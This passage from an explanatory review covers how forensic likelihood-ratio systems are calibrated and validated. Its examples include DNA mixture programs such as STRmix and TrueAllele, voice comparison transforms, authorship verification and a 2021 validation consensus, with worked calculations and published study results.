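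This last reply concedes a good deal, because if the expert knows that the features are common, that knowledge is evidence, and by Vergeer's own ranking a calibrated system that included it would do at least as well. The remaining disagreement is over cases where nobody can model rarity reliably, in which Vergeer would use the similarity score and Morrison and Enzinger would not. A laboratory can check how much ignoring rarity affects its LRs by testing calibration separately for pairs with common and with rare measurements. In Morrison's example, such a test would show that the stated LR of 0.51 is too high for common traces and too low for rare ones.

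## DNA mixture software: checking very large and very small likelihood ratios

DNA software often reports LRs in the millions or billions, far above the range that can be tested with a collection of 200 glass objects. It also reports very small LRs, which support the claim that a suspect's DNA is absent from a sample. Forensic scientists check both kinds using two results credited to Turing, along with simulated DNA profiles of people who did not contribute to the sample.

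### From peaks to LRs

A forensic DNA profile covers about 20 places on the genome, called loci, where a short sequence repeats a number of times that varies between people. Each variant is called an allele, and everyone has two alleles per locus, which may be identical. A laboratory instrument shows each allele as a peak, which is taller when there is more DNA. In a mixture of several people's DNA, the peaks overlap. If there is very little DNA, some alleles leave no visible peak. The process used to copy the DNA also adds small false peaks called stutter.

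Probabilistic genotyping software compares H1, that a person of interest and some unknown people contributed to the mixture, with H2, that only unknown people did. The calculation appears in *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (Gill, Benschop and colleagues, 2021), whose authors include developers of the programs under review. The software lists every set of genotypes Sⱼ that the contributors could have. It gives each set a weight wⱼ, the probability of the observed peaks if that set is the right one. Then

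LR = Σ wⱼ P(Sⱼ | H1) / Σ wⱼ P(Sⱼ | H2).

Under H1, only sets that contain the person's own genotype have a probability above zero. Under H2, the probabilities depend on how common the alleles are in the population.

The LRs become so large because the software assumes the loci are independent and multiplies their LRs. For a clean profile from one person, the LR at a matching locus is 1 divided by the genotype's frequency. If a tenth of the population shares the genotype at each of 21 loci, the product is 10²¹. Very small LRs arise the same way, when a person's alleles are missing at several loci and the software multiplies factors such as 0.03.

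### The average LR of non-contributors

In a calibrated system, g(r) = r f(r), where g and f are the densities of the output under H1 and H2. Integrating both sides over all r gives

∫ r f(r) dr = ∫ g(r) dr = 1.

The left-hand side is the average LR when H2 is true. Non-contributors should therefore have an average LR of 1, however well the system discriminates. Most of them get LRs close to 0, and a few large LRs bring the average up to 1.

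The same condition limits how often a non-contributor can get a large LR. Replacing f(x) with g(x)/x gives

P(LR ≥ r | H2) = ∫ᵣ^∞ g(x)/x dx ≤ (1/r) ∫ᵣ^∞ g(x) dx ≤ 1/r.

At most one non-contributor in a million can get an LR of a million or more. Gill and colleagues call this bound the Turing expectation and describe calibration as a much more rigorous criterion. Swapping the hypotheses gives the corresponding rules for small LRs. The average of 1/LR over true contributors is 1, and at most one true contributor in a million can get an LR of one in a million or less.

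A program that ignores the DNA can pass both tests on non-contributors. Suppose it reports an LR of 1,000 with probability 1 in 1,000, and 0 otherwise. The average LR over non-contributors is then 1, and the 1/r bound holds for every r. But each output is just as common among true contributors as among non-contributors, so the actual LR is always 1.

The bound is also loose. In the calibrated Gaussian pair with s = 3, about 7 in 100,000 non-contributors get an LR of 1,000 or more, while the bound allows 100. Multiplying all the system's LRs by seven would not break the bound at any threshold.

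With this error, the average LR under H2 would be 7 instead of 1, but the average varies too much between samples to reveal the error reliably. For a calibrated Gaussian pair, the variance of the LR under H2 is exp(s²) − 1. With s = 3 the standard deviation is 90, so the average over 1,225 independent comparisons has a standard error of 90/35, or about 2.6, around a true mean of 1.

Half of that mean comes from LRs above 90, which only one non-contributor in 740 gets. With s = 5, half of it comes from LRs above about 270,000, which only one non-contributor in 3.5 million gets. A test with 100,000 non-contributors would probably include none of these, so the average LR would be well below 1 even though the system is calibrated. This helps explain why the measure based on the average LR did so badly in the simulations by Vergeer, van Schaik and Sjerps.

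### How many comparisons a large LR needs

Suppose a laboratory compares 10,000 non-contributors with its mixtures and none gets an LR above a million. If the rate of such LRs is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.0003. The test therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, while calibration requires it to be below 1 in a million. To confirm that, the laboratory would need about three million independent comparisons without any LR above a million.

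If half of all true contributors get an LR above a million, the 10,000 comparisons support an actual LR for results above a million of at least 0.5/0.0003, or about 1,700.

Small LRs are even harder to check because the test requires true contributors. A laboratory can compare one mixture with any number of non-contributors, but each mixture has only two to four true contributors. To test more true contributors, the laboratory has to prepare and analyse more mixtures.

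### What simulated non-contributors can test

A computer can simulate non-contributors by drawing alleles at random according to their population frequencies. The software calculates the weights for a mixture only once and can then compare the mixture with many simulated people.

Cybergenetics, which makes the program TrueAllele, gives an example in slides from 2025. The company compared 50 genotypes inferred from ten five-person mixtures with increasingly large sets of references.

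| Comparisons | Share with LR above 1 | Largest LR |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.8% | 370 |
| 50,000 | 0.88% | 1,400 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.57% | 38,000 |

As a laboratory tests more non-contributors, the share settles down but the largest LR keeps rising. Cybergenetics therefore argues against reporting only LRs above the highest one seen in a non-contributor, because that threshold depends on how many people the laboratory tested. The largest LR is also not a sign of miscalibration, since the 1/r bound allows up to 130 LRs of 38,000 or more in five million comparisons.

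For even larger LRs, Gill and colleagues suggest importance sampling. The computer draws genotypes that are likely for a contributor according to the software, rather than drawing random people until one fits the mixture. It then counts each genotype as 1/LR of a person to correct for this selection. A genotype with an LR of a billion counts as a billionth of a person, so a few thousand draws can be enough to estimate a rate of one in a billion.

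However, a program that calculates its LRs consistently will pass this kind of test even if it interprets the peaks badly. Let w(G) be the probability of the peaks if a person with genotype G contributed, and P(G) the frequency of G in the population. Under H2 a random member of the population takes the place of the person of interest, so the probability of the peaks is Σ P(G) w(G). The average LR over simulated non-contributors is then

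Σ P(G) w(G) / Σ P(G) w(G) = 1,

whatever the values of w(G), apart from small corrections for shared ancestry. Suppose the software wrongly infers a genotype that one person in a billion has. That person gets an LR of a billion, everybody else gets 0, and the average is 1. But the true contributor also gets 0, and only a comparison with the true contributor reveals the mistake. Simulated non-contributors are therefore good for finding programming errors and inconsistent calculations, but they say little about whether the model of the peaks is right.

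They also differ from actual suspects. A suspect may be the brother of a contributor, or come from a group in which many people share the same alleles. Flores, Ly and colleagues (2023), in *Decreased Accuracy of Forensic DNA Mixture Analysis*, examined 244 human groups and found more false inclusions in groups with lower genetic diversity and in mixtures with more contributors.

Related contributors cause a different problem. *Investigation into the effect of mixtures comprising related people* describes mixtures of DNA from siblings or from a parent and child, analysed with the program STRmix. When the analysts assumed three contributors to a two-person mixture, a very large number of non-contributors got LRs close to 1, many of which favoured the wrong hypothesis.

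### Tests on the PROVEDIt mixtures

Testing the software's model of the peaks requires real mixtures from known people. NIST wrote in the 2021 draft of its review *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, completed in 2024) that there was too little public data for outsiders to assess the reliability of such software. Much of the published testing uses PROVEDIt, a public collection of mixtures with known contributors.

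Hannig and colleagues, most of them at NIST, applied an early version of the interval test to LRs from two programs, which they call A and B, for PROVEDIt mixtures of two and three people. Program A overstated the evidence more and more as its LRs rose above 1, and program B seemed to overstate it by a little under a factor of 10. Hannig and colleagues add that nobody can demonstrate calibration for large LRs from these data.

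A larger NIST study compared the commercial program STRmix with the open-source program EuroForMix. Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021), in *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, selected 428 mixtures of two, three or four people, prepared from the DNA of 22 individuals. They made 1,257 comparisons with true contributors and 1,257 with non-contributors, who were real people from a US population sample.

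| | STRmix | EuroForMix |
|---|---|---|
| Non-contributors with LR above 1 | 17 | 209 |
| Largest LR of a non-contributor | 587 | 167 |
| True contributors with LR below 1 | 26 | 6 |

The two programs did not differ significantly in discrimination. EuroForMix gave higher LRs to both contributors and non-contributors, so more of its LRs wrongly supported inclusion and fewer wrongly supported exclusion. Four-person mixtures accounted for 162 of its 209 misleading LRs for non-contributors. These counts alone do not show that either program is miscalibrated.

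Two results for true contributors are more serious. In two mixtures of two people each, STRmix gave the minor contributor an LR of 0, while EuroForMix gave about 10²⁸ and 10¹⁹. A calibrated system never gives a true contributor an LR of 0, and a single such result makes Cllr infinite. Almost all the loci favoured inclusion, but one had an LR of 0, which made the product across loci 0. STRmix searches for plausible explanations of the peaks by random sampling. When Riman and colleagues ran the search for ten times as long, the LRs rose to about 10²⁵ and 10²⁰. They note that an analyst in a real case would check the program's diagnostics and might notice such a failure.

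STRmix's developers have objected to the study's design. Buckleton, Susik and colleagues point out in *A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix™* (2023) that another program had already removed some stutter peaks from the input files, although both EuroForMix and STRmix need them. The files also contained kinds of stutter that the version of EuroForMix used in the study could not model. The counts may therefore partly reflect how the data were prepared.

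### Why EuroForMix overstates LRs near 1

Buckleton and colleagues wanted to know why the two programs disagree so often about non-contributors. Three of them developed STRmix but declare no financial interest in it, and Susik developed a third program.

Their explanation, taken from a 2021 book by Ronald Meester and Klaas Slooten, concerns how the programs treat unknown quantities, such as each person's share of the DNA and the variability of the peak heights. STRmix averages over the plausible values. EuroForMix, as most laboratories use it, chooses the values that fit the peaks best, separately for H1 and H2. If H1 wrongly includes somebody, EuroForMix can adjust the shares and the variability so that the peaks fit better with that person included.

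In the paper's small made-up example, allele A has a peak of height 1,000 and allele B one of 1,100, as expected from a single person with both alleles. H1 adds a second contributor, a suspect with two copies of B. Choosing the best-fitting values gives an LR of 1.04, because the peaks still fit if the suspect's share is almost nothing. Averaging over all amounts of DNA up to 30,000 units gives an LR of 0.0088, because most of those amounts would have produced very different peaks. But averaging also has a weakness, because the LR depends on the assumed range, and doubling the upper limit would roughly halve it.

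Separate fitting also breaks the rule that non-contributors have an average LR of 1. Under H1, the values fitted for H1 fit at least as well as those fitted for H2, so the LR is at least as high as it would be if the H2 values were used under both hypotheses. Using the H2 values under both would give an average of 1 over simulated non-contributors, as shown above, so EuroForMix's average must be 1 or more.

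To test calibration, Buckleton and colleagues used results from 129 PROVEDIt mixtures published by Cheng, Bleka and colleagues (2021), a group that included developers of both programs. The results covered 338 comparisons with true contributors and 31,912 with non-contributors. The table gives the counts for part of the scale. For STRmix's outputs between 1 and 10, for example, the actual LR is (4/338)/(82/31,912), or 4.6.

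| Stated LR | STRmix: contributors / non-contributors | Actual LR | EuroForMix: contributors / non-contributors | Actual LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 2 / 324 | 0.58 | 1 / 5,714 | 0.017 |
| 1 to 10 | 4 / 82 | 4.6 | 3 / 2,073 | 0.14 |
| 10 to 100 | 2 / 18 | 10 | 3 / 151 | 1.9 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4 / 2 | 190 | 5 / 27 | 17 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 12 / 3 | 380 | 3 / 3 | 94 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 11 / 2 | 520 | 16 / 9 | 170 |
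| 100,000 to 1 million | 9 / 4 | 210 | 12 / 3 | 380 |

From 0.1 to 1,000, STRmix's actual LRs fall within the stated ranges, while EuroForMix's fall below them. An LR between 1 and 10 from EuroForMix is actually evidence that the person did not contribute. The evidence against EuroForMix is strong here despite the small number of contributors. Even if the true rate among contributors were three times as high as observed, the actual LR would be only about 0.4. The evidence for STRmix is weaker because only six contributors had LRs between 0.1 and 10, so an error of a factor of two or three could easily go unnoticed.

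Both programs do badly for LRs above 10,000. Four non-contributors got an LR of at least 100,000 from STRmix and three from EuroForMix, but the 1/r bound allows an average of at most 0.3 in 31,912 comparisons. The average LR over all non-contributors is at least 13 for STRmix and 12 for EuroForMix, when it should be 1. Buckleton and colleagues say that accuracy can't be expected at this end of the scale because the counts are so small. That would explain finding too few non-contributors with high LRs, but there are too many. However, the comparisons are not independent, since many mixtures share contributors, and one person who resembles a contributor could account for several of the high LRs. An unnoticed relative or a contaminated sample could also be responsible.

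About three quarters of the true contributors are missing from the published table, which stops at an LR of a billion. Nearly all of them must have had higher LRs, and the 31,912 non-contributors provide no information about LRs that high.

Other results support the explanation of the difference near 1. Susik and Sbalzarini (2023) ran Susik's program on all 428 of Riman and colleagues' mixtures. The program uses almost the same model of the peaks as STRmix and also averages over the unknown values, and its LRs for non-contributors tend to be close to STRmix's. This suggests that the difference does not come from details of STRmix's programming, but it does not independently support the model of the peaks. EuroForMix's fitted variability for the same mixtures was up to 3.3 times as high under H1 as under H2 when the person had not contributed.

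Buckleton and colleagues also created 10,000 false contributors to a difficult four-person mixture by recombining the alleles of the real ones. EuroForMix gave 99.98% of them an LR above 1, and STRmix 41%. This tests extreme cases rather than calibration, because H2 refers to random members of the population, who rarely share so many alleles with the real contributors.

The only earlier calibration study of STRmix among these sources was also by people connected with the program. In *Applying calibration to LRs produced by a DNA interpretation software*, Bright, Jones Dukes and colleagues (2019) found that posterior probabilities based on STRmix's LRs roughly matched the observed share of true contributors.

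Some laboratories respond to the uncertainty by not reporting low LRs. According to Buckleton and colleagues, a German expert group advised calling any LR below a million inconclusive, partly because four programs had differed by up to four orders of magnitude on the same samples. The Netherlands Forensic Institute does not report LRs below 10,000. Such rules protect people from weak false inclusions, but the LRs they discard are the only ones a laboratory can realistically test. A laboratory that also applies them to LRs below 1 withholds evidence that could help to clear a suspect.

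### STRmix and TrueAllele in a US federal case

In a federal drug case in California, two programs analysed the same DNA from a plastic bag. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, reports that STRmix gave an LR of 24 in favour of the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed. For the same hypothesis, TrueAllele gave an LR between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. The corresponding LRs for H1, that the defendant had contributed, were 1/24 and at most 1/1,200,000.

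Thompson had advised the prosecution, which asked the court to exclude the DNA evidence. The court held a hearing but never ruled. The prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge, and the defendant accepted a plea agreement in March 2023.

Most of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of data. Laboratories usually ignore peaks below a certain height, measured in relative fluorescence units (rfu), because small peaks may be noise. In their commentary on Thompson's report, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) count 24 peaks in the STRmix data, which had a threshold of 40 rfu, and 210 in the TrueAllele data. When they ran STRmix with other thresholds, the LR changed enormously. Perlin works for Cybergenetics.

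| Threshold (rfu) | Peaks | STRmix LR |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11 | 1/3.35 |
| 40 (as reported in the case) | 24 | 1/24 |
| 20 | 38 | 1/30,500,000 |
| 10 | 54 | 1/4,800,000 |

Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), including Buckleton, a developer of STRmix, did a similar experiment in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*. They obtained an LR of 1/125,000 with a threshold of 25 rfu. The LR rose to 1/4 when they used a threshold of 10 rfu and assumed a third contributor, for whom they saw no evidence.

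Thompson recommends repeating such analyses with different thresholds to see whether the result is robust. Kalafut and colleagues object that the analyst would have several LRs and no way of knowing which is best, and might be tempted to choose the most convenient. They also argue that the programs' agreement at low thresholds does not show that these LRs are right, because the additional peaks may be artefacts. Both sides favour testing on samples with known contributors, and Thompson stresses that these samples should closely resemble the evidence.

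*A tale of two PG systems* reports a broader comparison, in which Greenspoon, Schiermeier-Wood and Jenkins, of Virginia's state forensic laboratory, ran 48 mock samples through STRmix and TrueAllele, making 152 comparisons. The programs led to the same conclusion in about 91% of them. They contradicted each other in two of the other 14, and in the remaining 12 one program was inconclusive. When the researchers reanalysed seven of the mixtures in STRmix with a threshold of 10 rfu, its LRs for people who had left little DNA moved closer to TrueAllele's. Greenspoon and Schiermeier-Wood had earlier published a validation of TrueAllele with Perlin.

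The disagreement over the plastic bag does not prove that either program is miscalibrated. Suppose one calibrated system uses 24 peaks and gets an LR of 1/24, while another calibrated system uses the same peaks and many more and gets 1/1,200,000. The additional peaks then have an LR of 1/50,000. A shift this strong towards exclusion would happen in at most one in 50,000 cases if the defendant had contributed, but it could be quite ordinary if he had not. The real programs also differ in their models, so this argument shows only that both LRs could be calibrated.

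Calibration describes how a system performs over many cases. A laboratory could test STRmix's LR of 1/24 by preparing several hundred similar low-level mixtures, applying the 40 rfu threshold and counting how often such LRs occur for contributors and non-contributors. This would not work for TrueAllele's LR of 1/1,200,000. To show directly that true contributors get an LR that low no more often than the bound of 1 in 1.2 million, a laboratory would need about 3.6 million comparisons with true contributors, none of them giving such an LR. Riman and colleagues had 1,257 comparisons with true contributors.

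Even if both programs passed every feasible test, a court would still have to choose between their LRs. Calibration isn't enough to decide, because a program that ignores most of the peaks can be as well calibrated as one that uses them all. A better guide is to score both programs on the same realistic samples with a proper scoring rule such as Cllr, which also measures discrimination. The scores would show which program is more informative on average for samples of this kind, but the other program could still give the better LR in the defendant's case.

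## Voice recordings in court cases: calibrating on data that match the case

A laboratory can mix DNA samples to resemble its evidence, but voice recordings that resemble those in a particular case are harder to find. A person sounds different when shouting, whispering or ill, and a recording also depends on the microphone, the background noise and the telephone line. LRs calibrated for clear speech may be badly wrong for a muffled call, so a forensic scientist may have to fit a new calibration transform for each case.

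### From a raw score to an LR

Suppose the police have a recording of a threatening call and a recorded interview with a suspect. Software measures the acoustic properties of both voices and compares them, allowing for how much voices vary in the population. The result has the form of a log-LR, but Morrison treats it only as a score because the model behind it has many parameters estimated from few speakers. The calibration transform that turns this score into an LR has only two parameters, so a moderate amount of data is enough to fit it.

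In each pair of calibration recordings, one should resemble the call and the other the interview. Suppose the scores of same-speaker pairs follow a normal distribution with mean μₛ, and those of different-speaker pairs one with mean μ_d, both with standard deviation σ. The LR of a score x is the ratio of the two densities. Because the standard deviations are equal, the constants cancel, and

ln LR = [(x − μ_d)² − (x − μₛ)²] / 2σ².

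Multiplying out the squares removes the x² terms and leaves a straight line:

ln LR = b × [x − (μₛ + μ_d)/2], where b = (μₛ − μ_d)/σ².

The LR is 1 when the score is halfway between the two means. The slope is steeper when the means are further apart and the scores vary less around them. In Morrison's scales example, the means are 3 and 6 and the standard deviation is 1, so the slope is 3 and the midpoint is 4.5. This gives the transform from the first section, ln LR = −13.5 + 3x.

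If comparing the call with the interview gives a score of 5.5, the log-LR is 3, and the forensic scientist reports an LR of 20 in favour of the suspect having made the call, rather than somebody else from the relevant population. Calibrating a second time would change nothing, because the log-LRs now have means of ±4.5 and a standard deviation of 3, so the slope would be 9/3² = 1 and the midpoint 0.

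### Logistic regression and skewed scores

Real scores rarely follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, so forensic scientists usually fit the line by logistic regression. This method finds the intercept and slope directly, by minimising the logarithmic penalty on the calibration data. If both kinds of pair get equal weight, the result is the straight line with the lowest Cllr. The scores need not be normal, provided that a straight line is the right transform, as it is for two exponential distributions with different means.

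If the right transform is a curve, logistic regression can only approximate it with a straight line. Morrison's simulation with skewed scores, mentioned two sections ago, gives the same-source scores a long lower tail, a pattern he has seen in real data. A low score is then weaker evidence for different sources than it would be with normal scores. At a score of 2, the ratio of his two densities is about 1/13, but the line −13.5 + 3x gives 1/1,800. Logistic regression would fit a flatter line to these scores, but any line with a positive slope falls without limit as the score drops, whereas the actual LR doesn't go below about 1/13 in this part of the scale. In the simulation, logistic regression still gave more consistent results than fitting two normal curves.

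More flexible transforms have other problems. PAV overfits, and its output stays constant wherever the calibration data contain only one kind of pair. Another option is to fit a smooth curve to each set of scores and divide one curve by the other, but then a pair with a higher score can get a lower LR.

### Bi-Gaussianized calibration

Morrison's 2024 method, bi-Gaussianized calibration, transforms the scores using a curve that always rises, so that their overall distribution resembles that of a calibrated pair of Gaussians.

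1. Calculate scores for the calibration data and the validation data.
2. Calibrate the first set provisionally, for example by logistic regression.
3. Calculate the Cllr of the result.
4. Find the Gaussian pair with the same Cllr.
5. Pool the original calibration scores, giving half the total weight to each kind of pair. Match each score to the log-LR that has the same share of the Gaussian pair's outputs below it.
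6. Apply this transform to the validation data and to the score from the case.

Step 4 works because a Gaussian pair has only one free parameter, s, so each value of Cllr corresponds to exactly one pair. Morrison calculated Cllr numerically for a range of values of s and fitted the curve

ln Cllr = 17.7 × [exp(−0.00933 s²) − 1].

Solving for s² gives

s² = −ln(1 + ln(Cllr)/17.7) / 0.00933.

A Cllr of 0.24, for example, gives an s² of 9, so the target is the pair with s = 3. In step 5, a score higher than half of the pooled scores then gets an LR of 1, one higher than three quarters of them gets an LR of about 90, and one higher than 90% of them gets an LR of about 1,100.

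Morrison compared the method with logistic regression and PAV on two simulated and two real sets of scores. The real sets are voice scores from 61 speakers in the forensic_eval_01 benchmark and glass scores from 320 objects. The table gives each transform's Cllr on scores that Morrison had not used to fit it.

| Scores | Bi-Gaussianized | Logistic regression | PAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, normal | 0.216 | 0.213 | 0.220 |
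| Simulated, skewed | 0.140 | 0.134 | 0.137 |
| Voices | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.168 |
| Glass | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The new method is no better than logistic regression by this measure. Morrison nevertheless considers it better calibrated, because its LRs are distributed more like those of a Gaussian pair with the same Cllr. This argument is weak. Both transforms leave the scores in essentially the same order, so the two methods have almost the same Cllr-min, and if their Cllr is equal, their Cllr-cal is almost equal too. A system can also be perfectly calibrated without its log-LRs being normally distributed. Step 5 ignores which pairs are same-source, so it gives the pooled outputs the right distribution without ensuring that each output has the right frequency under each hypothesis.

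The evidence for the method is better in small samples and at the extremes. Morrison fitted each transform to 1,000 simulated calibration sets from 50 sources and another 1,000 from 100, and tested them all on the same 20,000 scores. Logistic regression had a slightly lower median Cllr than the new method, but its worst results were much worse. PAV did worst overall. In the glass data, about 80% of the different-source pairs had a score of minus infinity, which Morrison replaced with the lowest finite score. Logistic regression turned these into LRs of around 10⁻⁷⁶, while the new method gave about 1/468,000. This difference barely changes Cllr, because both LRs correctly favour the different-source hypothesis.

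### Caps on extreme LRs

Even the new method gave one pair of glass fragments an LR of 10¹⁵, which no collection of 320 objects can justify. In a 2016 paper, Vergeer and colleagues proposed capping such LRs with a method called Empirical Lower and Upper Bounds. Morrison reports that the bounds for the same glass data are about 1/316 and 34,000. Any LR outside this range is replaced by the nearest bound.

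A short calculation shows why limits of this size are reasonable. Consider a user whose prior odds are 1 to t and who considers the two errors equally serious. Without evidence, this user always chooses H2. With the system, the user chooses H1 whenever the LR is above t, which reduces the number of errors only if

share of H1-true outputs above t > t × share of H2-true outputs above t.

If no different-source pair in the test had an LR above t, the right-hand side is 0, and the system seems useful however large t is. A cautious forensic scientist might assume that one more different-source pair would have had an LR above t. The glass data contain 51,040 different-source pairs, so the share with an LR above t becomes 1/51,041, and the system is useful only if t is below 51,041. The same argument with the 320 same-source pairs gives a lower limit of 1/321. The limits for the glass data are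 slightly stricter than these.

The upper limit may still be too high, because the 51,040 pairs share only 320 objects and are not independent. The lower limit shows that there is little support for the 1/468,000 from bi-Gaussianized calibration, a value that depends on assuming the tails are normal.

Capping deliberately makes some LRs too weak. If the actual LR is a million, a report of 34,000 understates it, although the report can say "at least 34,000". Another option is to shrink all the LRs towards 1. For bi-Gaussianized calibration, Morrison suggests reducing s, for instance to 90% of its calculated value. If s is 3, this would lower the median LR of same-source pairs from 90 to 38. Someone still has to decide how much to shrink the LRs, and stronger shrinkage raises Cllr.

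### West Yorkshire speakers and southern English data

All these methods assume that the calibration data resemble the case. Morrison describes an English case in which they did not, which he had documented in *Admissibility of forensic voice comparison testimony in England and Wales* (2018). The speakers had West Yorkshire accents, and the disputed recordings came from a hidden microphone in a car, with engine and traffic noise. The calibration data were clear recordings of people speaking standard southern British English. There was only one recording of each person, so the same-speaker pairs consisted of two parts of the same recording. (Strictly speaking, the system used these data to normalise its scores, which Morrison says serves a similar purpose to calibration.)

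These mismatches can distort an LR in different directions. A vowel that is common in West Yorkshire may be rare among southern speakers, so a system calibrated on southern speakers may give too high an LR when two people merely share a West Yorkshire accent. Car noise tends to make two recordings of the same person less alike. Two parts of one recording share a microphone, a room and the speaker's mood. If a transform is fitted to such pairs, normal day-to-day variation in a person's voice may therefore count as evidence of different speakers. Without suitable recordings, nobody can tell which error is largest.

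Testing the system on more southern speakers would not reveal the problem. Suppose their scores follow the normal distributions from the earlier example, with means of 3 and 6. For West Yorkshire speakers, suppose the shared accent raises the different-speaker mean to 4.5 and nothing else changes. The right transform for them would be

ln LR = 1.5x − 7.875.

A score of 5.5 then has an actual LR of 1.5, but the system outputs 20. For a score of 5, the system outputs an LR of 4.5, favouring the same speaker, although the actual LR is 0.7 and favours different speakers. If the forensic scientist validates the system on other southern speakers, Cllr is 0.24 and the calibration looks perfect. On West Yorkshire speakers, Cllr would be 1.13, which is worse than that of a system that always outputs an LR of 1.

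A larger validation set of southern speakers would still support the wrong result, with greater precision. In casework, forensic scientists usually split one collection of recordings into calibration and validation data, so both halves have the same faults. Morrison therefore calls the choice of data "a pre-empirical decision", meaning that it has to be made before any testing.

### Authorship verification without calibration data

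For written evidence, matching data can be even harder to find. A linguist testing whether a suspect wrote a threatening letter would need many threatening letters by known authors. Barlow, Nini and Manino try to avoid this requirement in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, published in July 2026.

Barlow and colleagues start from LambdaG, a program that first replaces most content words with their parts of speech. For each remaining word or symbol in the disputed text, it calculates how probable that item is under a model of the suspect's writing and under 30 models of other people's writing. It then adds up the logarithms of the ratios between these probabilities. The total has the form of a log-LR but is far too extreme. Many values lie between 50 and 100, and one exceeds 3,300. They suspect that repetition is the cause, because the program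 counts each recurrence of a habit as new evidence. Multiplying LRs for related measurements may have caused a similar error in the paint system.

Their best remedy, the Hapax Correction, multiplies the log-LR by the share of items that occur only once in the disputed text. If 100 out of 1,000 items occur only once, a base-10 log-LR of 40 becomes 4. The correction requires no fitting to calibration data. Across 15 collections of texts, from academic papers to tweets, it had a lower Cllr than logistic regression in 45% of tests, with each collection weighted equally. On the 12 collections for which the researchers used whole texts, each method had the lower Cllr six times. The correction's Cllr ranged from 0.23 for chat logs to 0.86 for news articles.

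Each method does better in some conditions. With only 40 or 60 calibration comparisons, logistic regression sometimes had a Cllr above 1, probably because it overfitted. But on long work emails its Cllr fell below 0.005 in some tests, while the correction's never fell below 0.05. The correction also failed on text messages when there were only about 100 words of the suspect's known writing. Barlow and colleagues have no proof of why it works, and they do not report Cllr-min, so it is unclear how much of the remaining penalty is due to miscalibration. They accept that a linguist must validate the correction for each case. Validation requires texts like those in the case, so the correction removes the need for calibration data but does not solve the problem of mismatch.

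### The 2021 consensus on validation

*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed guidance on these questions. Its 13 authors, two of them anonymous, include researchers, forensic practitioners and a representative of a Dutch prosecutor's office. Their recommendations apply to systems that output numerical LRs.

Every such system should end with a calibration model. Both the calibration and the validation data should represent the relevant population and reflect the conditions of the two recordings in the case, including any differences between them. The validation data should not include any speaker whose recordings were used in training. Whether the data are similar enough to the case is a subjective judgement, and the forensic scientist should tell the court this and describe the data. Measurements such as the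 signal-to-noise ratio or the amount of compression can inform this judgement. If no suitable data are available, the scientist should not compare the recordings.

The validation report should include Cllr and a Tippett plot, and the only threshold for Cllr should be 1. Morrison and colleagues explain that a calibrated system with a high Cllr is still useful, because several weak pieces of evidence can add up. Three independent LRs of 5 combine to 125. They acknowledge that a Cllr below 1 does not guarantee good calibration. The scientist should therefore also inspect the Tippett plot for bias, and stop if the results are not well calibrated. But they do not say how much bias is too much, and for large LRs, miscalibration is hard to see on the plot.

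A further check compares the LR from the case with those from the validation. If the validation LRs ranged from 1/1,000 to 100, an LR of 10,000 in the case would be suspicious and might indicate a mismatch. This check would not have helped in the West Yorkshire example above, because an LR of 20 is well within the range for the southern speakers.

The consensus is not a national or international standard. In England and Wales, the Criminal Practice Directions, as revised in 2015, require "a sufficiently reliable scientific basis" for expert evidence, but that requirement does not specify how an expert should show that LRs are calibrated. *Admissibility of forensic voice comparison testimony in England and Wales* concludes that courts there have reasoned inconsistently about voice evidence. One of the sources Morrison cites for the principle that LRs should be well calibrated is a 2021 code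 on evaluative opinions by the Forensic Science Regulator, who oversees forensic work in England and Wales.

Some experts compare voices mainly by listening and by measuring selected sounds. Kirchhuebel, Brown and Foulkes (2023), in *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison*, propose validating this approach by testing each expert's competence. After Morrison objected, they replied in *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023) that the idea of only one acceptable way to validate a method "defies common sense" and contradicts the consensus itself. Competency tests can show how often an expert is right, but they can't test calibration if the expert doesn't state a numerical LR.

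### Whether courts need a calibration metric

The consensus does not ask forensic scientists to report Cllr-cal or any other metric that measures only calibration. Morrison defends this omission, arguing that a court should ask whether the system uses an appropriate calibration model and whether the scientist fitted it to appropriate data. An independent expert can answer both questions from a written description, which is often all the expert has, because the other side's software and data are rarely available. A calibration metric would not have helped in the West Yorkshire case.

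The choice of model can be wrong too. One commercial system shifted its scores so that 10% of different-speaker pairs scored above 0. This may suit investigators who want a false-alarm rate of 10%, but it does not produce LRs. In the example with means of 3 and 6, the shift would place an LR of 1 at a score of 4.28 instead of 4.5, and every LR would be about twice as high as it should be. A description of the method is enough to show that it is unsuitable. For errors that a description does not reveal, Morrison believes that a Cllr above 1 or a Tippett plot would usually expose gross miscalibration. He also argues that once a system has been calibrated with a suitable model, PAV-based measures reflect chance variation rather than miscalibration.

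The strongest reason to measure calibration anyway is that experts can approve a badly calibrated method. The paint system that Hannig and Iyer tested came from a textbook, yet its LR of 12,000 was at least 1,000 times too high. Morrison could reply that a final calibration stage would have corrected much of this, but his own results for skewed scores show that a standard calibration model can leave errors whose size nobody knows in advance. Hannig and Iyer's confidence bands address part of his objection about chance by showing which deviations are too large to attribute to it, although the bands would be wide with recordings of only 50 speakers.

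The two approaches detect different faults. If all the speakers in the data have the wrong accent, only a judgement about the data can reveal it. A reasonable model fitted to reasonable data may still give LRs that are ten times too high, which only a measurement can show. A court therefore has reason to ask for both, provided that the measurement is reported with its uncertainty.

Researchers at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, where devPAV originated, put more weight on measurement. In *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (September 2026), Vergeer argues that, from the standpoint of decision theory, how a system arrives at its LRs does not matter if they are well calibrated on relevant data. The paper also gives an example of what a measurement can add.

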